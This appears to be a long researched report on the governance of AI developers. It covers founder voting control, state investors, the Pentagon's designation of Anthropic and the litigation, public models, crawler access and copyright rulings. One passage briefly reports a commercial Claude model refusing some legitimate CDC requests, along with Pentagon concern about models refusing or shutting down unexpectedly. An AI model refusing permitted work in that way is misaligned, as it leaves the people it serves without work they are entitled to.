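Anthropic's prospectus describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The argument is that building AI safely may mean giving up revenue, and that ordinary shareholders would punish directors who did so. If Anthropic held back a model and its shares fell 10% from the IPO price, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper. At a company with one vote per share, angry investors could then elect new directors who would release the model. Anthropic's investors could sell their shares or complain, but they couldn't replace the directors.

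Founder control also makes a hostile takeover nearly impossible. Even if a foreign government or a competitor bought every share on the market, the founders could still outvote it in every general shareholder vote, as long as they voted together.

There is some evidence that giving founders extra votes doesn't hurt investors. Lichtenberg cited data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of unusually promising companies can more easily insist on extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the better returns. Three years is also too short to test an arrangement that could last for decades, and share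 prices are a poor measure of safety.

Such arrangements have become common. In 2025, 41% of US IPOs had more than one class of shares, compared with an average of about 10% over the previous 45 years. Anthropic's investors knew the terms when they bought their shares.

A founder who can ignore investors still has to compete and pay the company's bills, and may rush a release because a rival is about to publish a better model. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that the company would not slow down alone and would want the rest of the industry to slow down too. If he is right, Anthropic's founders will rarely use the freedom from shareholders that their votes give them.

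### When founders are wrong

Critics of founder control object that nobody can remove a founder who makes serious mistakes. Meta's shareholders have tried to reduce Zuckerberg's power. In 2019, by outside estimates, about 68% of the votes not held by insiders supported replacing him as chairman with someone independent, and 83% supported ending the shares that carry ten votes each. His votes defeated both proposals. His control also let him spend tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality while many investors objected.

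The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that a founder may be the best person to lead a young company, but that this advantage tends to fade as the business changes and the founder ages. If the founder also sells or gives away shares, other shareholders bear more of the cost of a bad decision. Bebchuk and Kastiel recommended that extra votes expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

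Anthropic's founders now own about a tenth of the company, so they bear about 10 cents of every dollar that shareholders lose from a bad decision. After their planned donations, they would bear about 2 cents. They would also lose only about 2 cents of each dollar that Anthropic gave up by delaying a dangerous model. The effect on safety could go either way, because founders with smaller stakes depend less on the share price, which helps if their judgment is good but removes a restraint if it is poor.

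At Anthropic, unlike at the other three companies, a body outside the founders' control can elect enough directors to dismiss a chief executive. That makes the objection less serious, provided the Trust keeps its seats filled and its directors are willing to act. But the founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that this could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the Trust's independence. He called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

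Trustees can make mistakes too. They can stay as long as their fellow trustees keep renewing their terms, and public shareholders who think the Trust has been too timid or too strict cannot vote to change it.

It is also unclear who at Anthropic would decide whether to release a dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the Trust. But Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to defer to the board on whether to release a model. OpenAI's safety committee has authority over releases under a signed agreement with California. Anthropic's trustees would probably have to persuade their directors to intervene, and those directors would need to win a board vote before the release.

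## State money and state leverage, in China and elsewhere

A government can influence a developer without controlling its board. It can buy shares through a sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's savings, or pay for the computers used to train models. It can also attach conditions when it buys the developer's products, or restrict the developer's access to chips, customers and investors.

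The kind of power a state gains over AI developers depends on whether it invests in them, supplies computing power, buys their models or restricts chip exports. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC has bought shares in Anthropic, which give it a claim on the company's profits. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre supplied the machine that trained Apertus, an open model, and decides which projects get time on it. The Pentagon bought Anthropic's models and then tried to change the terms. The US government limits which chips Nvidia can sell to China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on shipping advanced chips were.

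### Sovereign funds in American developers

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), GIC and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company set up in 2024, have all bought stakes in large American developers. The table lists purchases that the developers announced.

| Fund | Developer | Share purchases |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI | October 2024 |
| MGX | Anthropic | February 2026, as a co-leader of the round |
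| MGX | xAI, now part of SpaceX | December 2024 and January 2026 |
| QIA | Anthropic | September 2025 and February 2026 |
| QIA | xAI, now part of SpaceX | December 2024 and January 2026 |
| GIC | Anthropic | September 2025; February 2026, as a leader; May 2026, as a co-leader |

The announcements left out how much each fund invested. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) indicates that GIC's stake is substantial, and *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) indicates the same about MGX. GIC co-led Anthropic's May round (MoneyWeek, *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*), when the price was equivalent to $58.90 a share. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading (EconoTimes, *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO*, 2026), so each dollar invested in May had become about $1.65.

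These stakes bring little voting power. The class of Anthropic shares each fund holds isn't public, but a fund with 1% of the company in voting Class A shares would have only about 0.7% of the general vote. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Elon Musk can outvote all other SpaceX shareholders. None of the three funds has a known representative on any of these companies' boards. MGX does have a director at the joint venture that took over TikTok's US business in January 2026, and it owns 15% of the venture.

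US law encourages foreign funds to remain passive investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government panel, can review even a small foreign stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat or access to technical secrets.

A fund can still have influence if a developer hopes it will invest again. In a July 2025 message to employees, published by WIRED, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that Gulf investors could gain "soft power" this way. He thought Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without their money. That argument has weakened since Anthropic's listing.

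The United States also has leverage over the funds' governments, because those governments want American chips. An agreement announced in May 2025 would let the United Arab Emirates import advanced Nvidia chips, and the country promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those it built at home.

### Who owns the Chinese developers

China's leading developers are mostly private companies. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek's early work. Company records from 2024 showed that he controlled about 84% of DeepSeek through two holding companies. Those records may be out of date, because the Financial Times reported in May 2026 that a state-backed semiconductor fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first outside funding round.

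| Developer | Main owners | Public listing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, with a minority held by people connected to High-Flyer (2024) | None |
| Alibaba | Dispersed public investors; a partnership of senior managers can nominate most directors | New York and Hong Kong |
| Moonshot | Founder Yang Zhilin; Alibaba, with about 36% in 2024; other investors, including Tencent | None |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Its founders, who came from Tsinghua University; technology companies; local state funds | Hong Kong, 8 January 2026 |
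| MiniMax | Founder Yan Junjie, whose shares carry extra votes; Alibaba; Tencent; the games company miHoYo | Hong Kong, 9 January 2026 |

Alibaba's position in China is much like Amazon's or Google's in the United States. It trains its own models, sells cloud services and owns shares in three of the other developers in the table.

Zhipu and MiniMax together raised about $1.2 billion from their stock market listings, around 1% of what Anthropic raised in November. Listing also made it easier for Americans to invest in them. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has barred Americans from many private investments in Chinese developers of powerful models, but it exempts publicly traded shares. Gulf states have invested in both American and Chinese developers. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority bought shares in MiniMax's offering, and a fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company had earlier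 invested in Zhipu.

### How the Chinese state influences private developers

The Chinese government can influence these companies whether or not it owns shares in them. Its most direct financial tool is the guidance fund, which invests public money alongside private investors in industries that officials want to develop. In March 2025, funds and companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu took part in three investments in Zhipu worth about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) in total. Local governments often expect such investments to bring jobs and offices to their area.

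A national AI fund that China created in 2025 has about 60 billion yuan. Alibaba promised that year to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. State investment therefore matters much more to a company like Zhipu than to Alibaba.

Licensing affects all of them. Since August 2023, developers that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register services that could influence public opinion and submit them to a security assessment. The rules require output to reflect "core socialist values". The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. The effects were visible in January 2025, when DeepSeek's app became popular and users found that it wouldn't discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Even with an 84% stake, Liang had no right to offer an unregistered alternative.

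Chinese officials also appear to restrict travel, although the evidence comes mainly from unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees had been made to hand over their passports.

The clearest case of investment control involves Manus, a company that makes AI agents using other developers' models. Its Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. China's Commerce Ministry began reviewing the deal the next month, and in April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the companies to cancel it. Moving a company abroad evidently doesn't put it beyond Chinese officials' reach while its founders still have ties to China.

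The US and Chinese governments both put pressure on chip purchases. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. After the US government relented that summer, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip, partly to help domestic suppliers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

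US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to remove its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

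On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

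The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so losing it would hardly have mattered. Hegseth's order to contractors was far more dangerous, because Anthropic relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for compute and sales, and all three also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the US military.

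Hegseth made the formal designation under two laws, which have to be challenged in different courts. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Later that month, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her, and the government appealed her order to the Ninth Circuit (Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026)).

Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, went mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond before imposing the penalties. She also found that the designation before her violated the law Hegseth cited, partly because Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk. She ruled that the law gave him no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

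The evidence for the designation was thin. The Pentagon gave its whole rationale in a four-page memo, where it warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim, and Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the memo told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

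Anthropic lost its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with its claims against some agencies. Lin also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September and upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and gave weight to Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report). It also found "ample support" for treating Claude's use in the Pentagon's information systems as a risk, whether the Pentagon or its contractors had installed it (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

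Anthropic can't switch Claude off remotely, but that doesn't fully answer the majority's concern, because a model can refuse a request by itself. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it and could reject one that refused too often. The risk of refusals is a good reason to test models or buy a different one, but not to treat their developer as a potential saboteur.

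The government told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions, so Lin's ruling on one did not overturn the other (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. It is unclear whether the government has appealed Lin's final judgment.

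For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but it can't enforce the wider boycott. Anthropic kept its two restrictions throughout, and federal agencies remained interested in its models. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designations in court, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

### Publicly funded models and computers

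Governments can also fund models and compute directly. Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion weights, and the team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens covering more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights, the code and the methods for rebuilding the training data, which commercial developers rarely do.

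A common estimate of the number of operations in a training run is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For Apertus, this gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 1/150 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. At the utilisation and chip price used in the earlier GPT-6 calculation, the run would have cost about $16 million.

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a partnership of the EU and European governments, had chosen 19 AI factories by October 2025. These are supercomputing centres that give start-ups, small companies and researchers computing time and technical help, often for free. EuroHPC does not build its own model. The EU has also proposed raising €20 billion from public and private sources to help finance up to five much larger "gigafactories". Epoch AI estimates that a single one-gigawatt data centre would cost more than that.

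The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computers, data and models. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024, and technology companies donated many of the resources. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, but the foundation asked for only $30 million for the pilot in its 2025 budget.

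OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day. The last column below shows how long each public budget would last at that rate.

| Public project | Cost or budget | Time at OpenAI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, final training run | About $16 million (estimate) | Under 3 hours |
| NAIRR, as the task force proposed | About $433 million a year | About 3 days |
| EuroHPC supercomputers and AI factories, 2021 to 2027 | About €1.4 billion a year | About 12 days |

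### Should governments build frontier models?

Supporters of a public developer argue that it could serve needs that companies neglect, such as languages with few speakers and research that requires full access to a model. It would have no shareholders demanding an early release, and it would give governments and public services an alternative if a foreign company raised its prices or withdrew access. Apertus shows that a small country can get some of these benefits cheaply.

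Competing at the frontier would be much more expensive. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about twice NASA's annual budget, and a public developer would have to keep spending at a similar rate because models go out of date quickly. In 2023, Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open models, but the institute has not stayed among the leading developers. Several governments could share the cost, as European countries do through EuroHPC, but they would have to agree on where to build, whom to hire and when to release a model.

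Political control is the more serious objection. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and ask a court to protect its right to criticise the government. A federal agency generally has no such right against its own government, so a president who wanted a public model to assist with mass surveillance could order its managers to remove any restriction on that use. Parliament or Congress could object, but the public might not learn of the order in time.

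Universities and multinational bodies offer some protection, because no single minister runs them. Publishing a model's weights also prevents a later government from withdrawing or secretly altering every copy. But publication makes misuse harder to stop, and the danger grows with the model's abilities. These safeguards therefore suit a model like Apertus better than one that can break into well-defended computer networks.

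At current budgets, governments would get more from public compute and modest open models than from trying to match OpenAI. Researchers could use them to study how models work and to train specialists who don't depend on a developer for access. A public frontier developer would need tens of billions of dollars a year and legal independence from the government that funds it, and none of the programmes above has both.

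## Who controls access to data on the web

AI developers need text to train on as well as money and chips, and most of that text is on websites that other people run. A site's owner can ask crawlers to stay away or have a network company block them, but neither step affects the copies that crawlers have already made.

### From a web page to a training set

A crawler works through a list of web addresses. When it reaches a new site, it is supposed to first read a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages the owner wants crawlers to avoid. It then requests the other pages one at a time. The site's server can send each page, refuse it or require payment. The crawler saves what it receives and adds any new links to its list.

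The developer's software extracts the main text from each saved page and discards the menus and adverts. It also removes near-identical copies, because a model that sees the same article hundreds of times tends to memorise it. Filters then remove pages that seem low in quality. Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* describes one method that keeps only pages similar to a reference set, which developers may choose by counting upvotes on Reddit. Another drops any page that contains a word on a list of obscenities. Only the remaining pages join the training corpus, so a site's owner can allow every crawler and still have no pages in it.

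Many developers download pages that Common Crawl, an American nonprofit, has already copied instead of crawling the web themselves. Gil Elbaz, who had earlier sold an advertising technology company to Google, founded Common Crawl in 2007. About once a month, it copies more than two billion pages, which anyone can download for free. Amazon hosts the archive, which is now larger than 10 petabytes. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of the archive. Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack that it covers only a very small part of the web.

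### Common Crawl and the publishers

Elbaz's family foundation has paid for most of Common Crawl's work. US tax filings collected in Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation* show that it gave $1.9 million of the $2.0 million in grants Common Crawl received between 2020 and 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each donated $250,000 in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), wrote that AI companies' donations cover a small fraction of its needs and that no donor controls what it collects or removes. But those two donations together exceeded the family foundation's average of about $380,000 a year.

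Publishers can ask Common Crawl to stop copying their sites and to remove old pages. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Common Crawl's public list of these requests includes the BBC, the Financial Times and more than 900 news sites entered by a trade association. In November 2025 The Atlantic found that Common Crawl's search tool wrongly showed "no captures" for more than 1,000 domains, and that the archive contained paywalled articles. Many news sites send the full article and rely on code in the reader's browser to hide it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code, so it saves the whole text.

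Skrenta denied lying to publishers. He said Common Crawl can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity, so it leaves a publisher's pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones from its search tools. Developers can still get the hidden pages by downloading whole files, without using the search tools.

In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade group whose members include The New York Times and the Associated Press, told Common Crawl to stop copying its members' protected content and delete the copies it had. The group wrote that Common Crawl had told some publishers it was complying, but later said that costs and technical delays prevented full removal, according to Search Engine Land. Another trade group, the News/Media Alliance, complained that some of its members' requests were more than two and a half years old, according to Playwire's *Common Crawl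 is an AI training pipeline*. Common Crawl could create new files without the disputed pages, but it couldn't recover the old files from developers who already have them.

### What robots.txt can express

A short robots.txt file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first rule is a request that GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, avoid the whole site. The second is a request that all other crawlers avoid only the drafts folder. OpenAI's search crawler has a different name, OAI-SearchBot, so the second rule applies to it and it may read everything outside that folder. Anthropic also uses separate crawlers for training and search.

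The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, made robots.txt a formal standard in 2022. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that, under the standard, robots.txt rules "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler can ignore the file or give a false name, although its developer may have promised in a contract or a code of practice to obey the rules.

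A rule in robots.txt applies to a named crawler and cannot limit what the crawler's owner later does with a page. This makes it hard to refuse AI training when a company uses the same crawler for other purposes. Googlebot, for example, collects pages for both Google's search index and its AI models. Site owners can add the name Google-Extended to robots.txt to keep their pages out of training for Google's Gemini models while still allowing Googlebot to visit, but this doesn't cover the AI-written answers in Google Search. A site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler to keep its pages from AI developers also withholds them from historians and linguists.

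### How many sites refuse, and who obeys

The first large study of these refusals was *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. They examined about 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three widely used training corpora. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the share of tokens in those corpora covered by robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost none in April 2023 to more than 5% in April 2024, and to more than a quarter for tokens from the most actively maintained domains.

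The table compares that study with later ones. Most of the results come from the summary in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026). The Cloudflare figure comes from Rijo's *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026), and the start-up figure comes from Mehri and colleagues. Cloudflare is a network company that handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains.

| Sites | Date | Share that refused |
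|---|---|---|
| Top news sites in ten countries | End of 2023 | 48% blocked OpenAI's crawlers |
| The 2,000 domains with the most text in three corpora | 2024 | 26.5% had restrictive rules |
| Random sample of domains in the same corpora | 2024 | 3.4% had restrictive rules |
| One million most popular sites | 2025 | 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot |
| Reputable news sites with a robots.txt file | 2025 | 60.0% disallowed at least one AI crawler |
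| Misinformation sites | 2025 | 9.1% disallowed at least one AI crawler |
| Cloudflare's customers | September 2026 | 17% blocked AI training |
| 569 start-ups selling software and financial services | October 2026 | 3.2% blocked a training crawler |

The studies count refusals in different ways, so small differences between their results mean little. But news publishers, whose articles are their product, refuse crawlers far more often than start-ups, whose websites mostly serve as advertising. Only 0.5% of the start-ups blocked an AI search crawler.

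For some websites, the network company Cloudflare, rather than the owner, made the choice to refuse AI training. By September 2025, more than 3.8 million domains used a Cloudflare service that writes a no-training preference into robots.txt for them (Cloudflare, 2025). A rise in refusals may therefore reflect Cloudflare's decisions as well as publishers' opinions.

To test whether crawlers obey robots.txt files, Kim and colleagues put different versions on websites they controlled and recorded what the crawlers did. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports that AI search crawlers complied about 90% of the time with one version but only 35% with another. Crawlers generally complied less as the rules became stricter. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites another study, which found that the major AI crawlers mostly respect robots.txt, and notes that some violations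 come from impostors using a known crawler's name.

A developer can also get pages from someone else's crawler. In November 2026, The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers accused Brave, which runs a browser and a search engine, of selling scraped articles to leading AI developers for training (Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*). If the accusation is true, blocking the developers' own crawlers would not have protected those articles.

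Developers may lose little performance by excluding pages whose owners have opted out of AI training. Fan and colleagues trained small language models with and without such pages, and reported in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) almost no difference in general knowledge. However, performance fell in specialised areas such as biomedicine when they left out the major publishers. A single newspaper therefore has little power to weaken a general model by opting out, though a large medical publisher may have more.

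### Preferences, licences and blocks

The IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences (AIPREF) in January 2025 to agree on standard wording for preferences such as "search, but not training", which sites would put in robots.txt or send with each page. The group planned to finish by that September, but its final call for comments drew unexpected objections, according to *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (IETF, 2025). By March 2026 the chairs were cutting disputed terms to produce a minimal version. The August draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), still carried a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus. The standard is not yet finished, and even when it is, it will only let sites request how their data is used.

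Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a site add terms and prices by pointing from its robots.txt to a second file, which might permit search, forbid training or require payment. The RSL Technical Steering Committee (2025) published version 1.0 on 10 December 2025 and counted more than 1,500 supporters. They include the Associated Press, The Guardian and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, but the committee did not name any large AI developer among them. RSL sets out clear terms for developers willing to pay, but others can ignore the file unless a network company blocks their crawlers.

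Cloudflare can control which crawlers reach a website because its computers sit between the site and its visitors. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. It also started testing Pay Per Crawl, which answers a crawler's request with the web's standard code for "Payment Required" and provides the page only if the crawler agrees to the price. Since June 2026, website owners have been able to charge for some pages and not others, and to vary the price. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reported in July that a new version was coming. Such a system can make money only from pages that AI developers are willing to pay for.

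Crawlers that collect pages for both search and training were a larger problem for Cloudflare. They made up 36.6% of crawling, according to figures reproduced in *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* in 2026. In July, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare would block Googlebot and its Apple and Microsoft equivalents on the sites of customers who refused to let their pages be used for training. Those sites might then have disappeared from search results. Cloudflare dropped the plan before its planned start on 15 September.

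Cloudflare added an option called Disallow AI Training. It blocks the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, but lets in the search crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft and adds a no-training rule for them to the site's robots.txt. Google and Apple honour such rules, and Microsoft is due to support them in early 2027, according to Southern (2026) in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*. Site owners can still choose a full block, which now shuts out these search crawlers too.

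Lee and Becker urged companies to run separate crawlers for separate purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic did so, and Cloudflare can now keep their training crawlers off a page. Google didn't, so it still receives the page, and the owner has to trust Google not to train on it.

Cloudflare has also gained power, because it decides which crawlers count as trustworthy and what happens on sites whose owners never change the settings. In August 2026 it made refusing AI training the default for sites funded by advertising (Rijo 2026, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*). Manic (2026) objects in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point* that Cloudflare's simple settings can't express a different policy for each crawler.

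### Companies that own the platforms

Google, Meta and SpaceX have large collections of data that other websites can't withhold from them. Users upload the data to the companies' own services and accept terms that allow the companies to use it.

Google confirmed to CNBC in June 2025 that it trains AI models on YouTube videos. YouTube then had about 20 billion videos. If Google used 1% of them, with an average length of 12 minutes, it would have 40 million hours of video. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, although YouTube's terms forbid such copying. People who upload videos can choose whether other companies may train on them, but not whether Google may.

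Meta trains on adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram. Europeans can object, partly because of EU data protection law, but Meta offers Americans no equivalent right. xAI was already training its Grok models on posts from the social network X when the two companies merged in March 2025. That June, X changed its terms to forbid other companies from training on its posts. SpaceX later gained X by buying xAI. Such data is useful but evidently not essential, since Anthropic competes at the frontier without owning a social network or video platform.

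Google's search engine gives it a different kind of advantage, because most publishers would lose too much search traffic if they blocked Googlebot. At a hearing in the US search monopoly case in May 2025, Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified that Google's search division could train its AI on pages whose owners had opted out of other AI training. According to a Google document shown in court, removing opted-out pages had cut one collection from 160 billion tokens to 80 billion. If Google had to honour those opt-outs in search as well, it could lose a lot of text.

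Competition authorities have taken different approaches to this:

- France's authority fined Google €250 million in March 2024 for breaking commitments to news publishers. Google had trained its Bard chatbot on their articles without telling them, and at first gave them no way to refuse without affecting how their work appeared in its other services.
- The US judge in the search case, Amit Mehta, declined in September 2025 to make Google give publishers an opt-out from AI uses.
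- The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google was imposing unfair terms on publishers and YouTube creators, and putting rival developers at a disadvantage by denying them YouTube's content.
- The UK's CMA proposed in January 2026 that Google let publishers keep their content out of its AI-written search answers and out of AI training outside search.

The British proposal would address the problem most directly, by letting publishers refuse AI uses and stay in search results. But only Google can see how it uses a page after copying it, so the regulator would need access to Google's internal systems to check that it complied.

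### Who gains when sites refuse

Publishers argue that AI has broken an old exchange, in which search engines copied their pages and sent them readers. In June 2025, Google crawled about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, OpenAI 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000, according to *Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking*. These ratios probably exaggerate the difference, because websites can't always tell when a visitor has come from an app. Even so, AI developers were taking far more pages than they returned in visits, and publishers pay to serve each page. Blocking crawlers also gives publishers a better chance of selling licences, because a developer has less reason to buy one for articles it can copy freely.

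Researchers and archivists reply that blocking crawlers also harms people publishers didn't mean to exclude. Longpre and colleagues warned that publishers trying to stop commercial crawlers would also block archives and academic projects. More than 12,000 research papers have cited Common Crawl. If reputable news sites leave it while misinformation sites stay, its data will represent the web less accurately, both for researchers who rely on it and for any models trained on it.

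Websites also began refusing crawlers after the leading developers had already copied their pages. Google and Meta have data from their own platforms as well, and OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for licences. A university or a new company has to start with the pages that remain open. The study by Fan and colleagues suggests that this is only a small handicap for general knowledge, and the Swiss team behind Apertus removed pages from older crawls if their owners had since opted out, before training its model. The handicap is likely to be greater in medicine and science, where a few publishers hold much of the best text.

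Publishers have good reason to refuse companies that compete with them for readers, and less reason to refuse an archive that serves historians. Common Crawl makes it hard to treat the two differently because it gives everyone the same files and doesn't ban AI training. It could offer disputed pages only to researchers who agree not to train commercial models, but that would end its policy of equal access. Most sites can block Common Crawl without losing much, but can't do the same with Googlebot, so the refusals reduce universities' access to data more than Google's.

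## Copyright rulings, licences and disclosure rules

Publishers whose articles a developer has copied may be able to sue over those copies or sell a licence for new ones. Both options depend on whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted work. US courts are deciding this case by case under the fair use doctrine, while EU law permits most copying for data analysis unless the owner objects.

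### The four fair use factors

The US Copyright Act gives judges four factors for deciding whether copying is fair use. The list is not exclusive, as the law firm Perkins Coie points out, and a defendant can lose on one factor and still win.

- Purpose: judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.
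- Nature of the work: novels and songs get more protection than factual writing.
- Amount: copying a whole work counts against the defendant, unless the new purpose requires it.
- Market: judges consider whether the use reduces the value of the work, including in markets its owner could reasonably enter.

The table shows which side won each factor in the three main rulings on AI training.

| Factor | Bartz v. Anthropic (training only) | Kadrey v. Meta | Thomson Reuters v. Ross |
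|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Ross, slightly |
| Amount | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Market | Anthropic | Meta, for lack of evidence against it | Thomson Reuters |

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* lists the sources as Books3, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic had also bought printed books, torn off their bindings and scanned the pages.

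Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books, its scanning of purchased books and its library of pirated books were separate uses. He called the training "exceedingly transformative" and found it fair, according to his own summary, reproduced in *Anthropic AI Decision on Copyright Fair Use* (Sookman, 2025). Scanning the purchased books was also fair, because Anthropic only replaced its paper copies with digital ones. But Anthropic had no right to keep pirated books in a permanent library, and Alsup sent that claim to trial.

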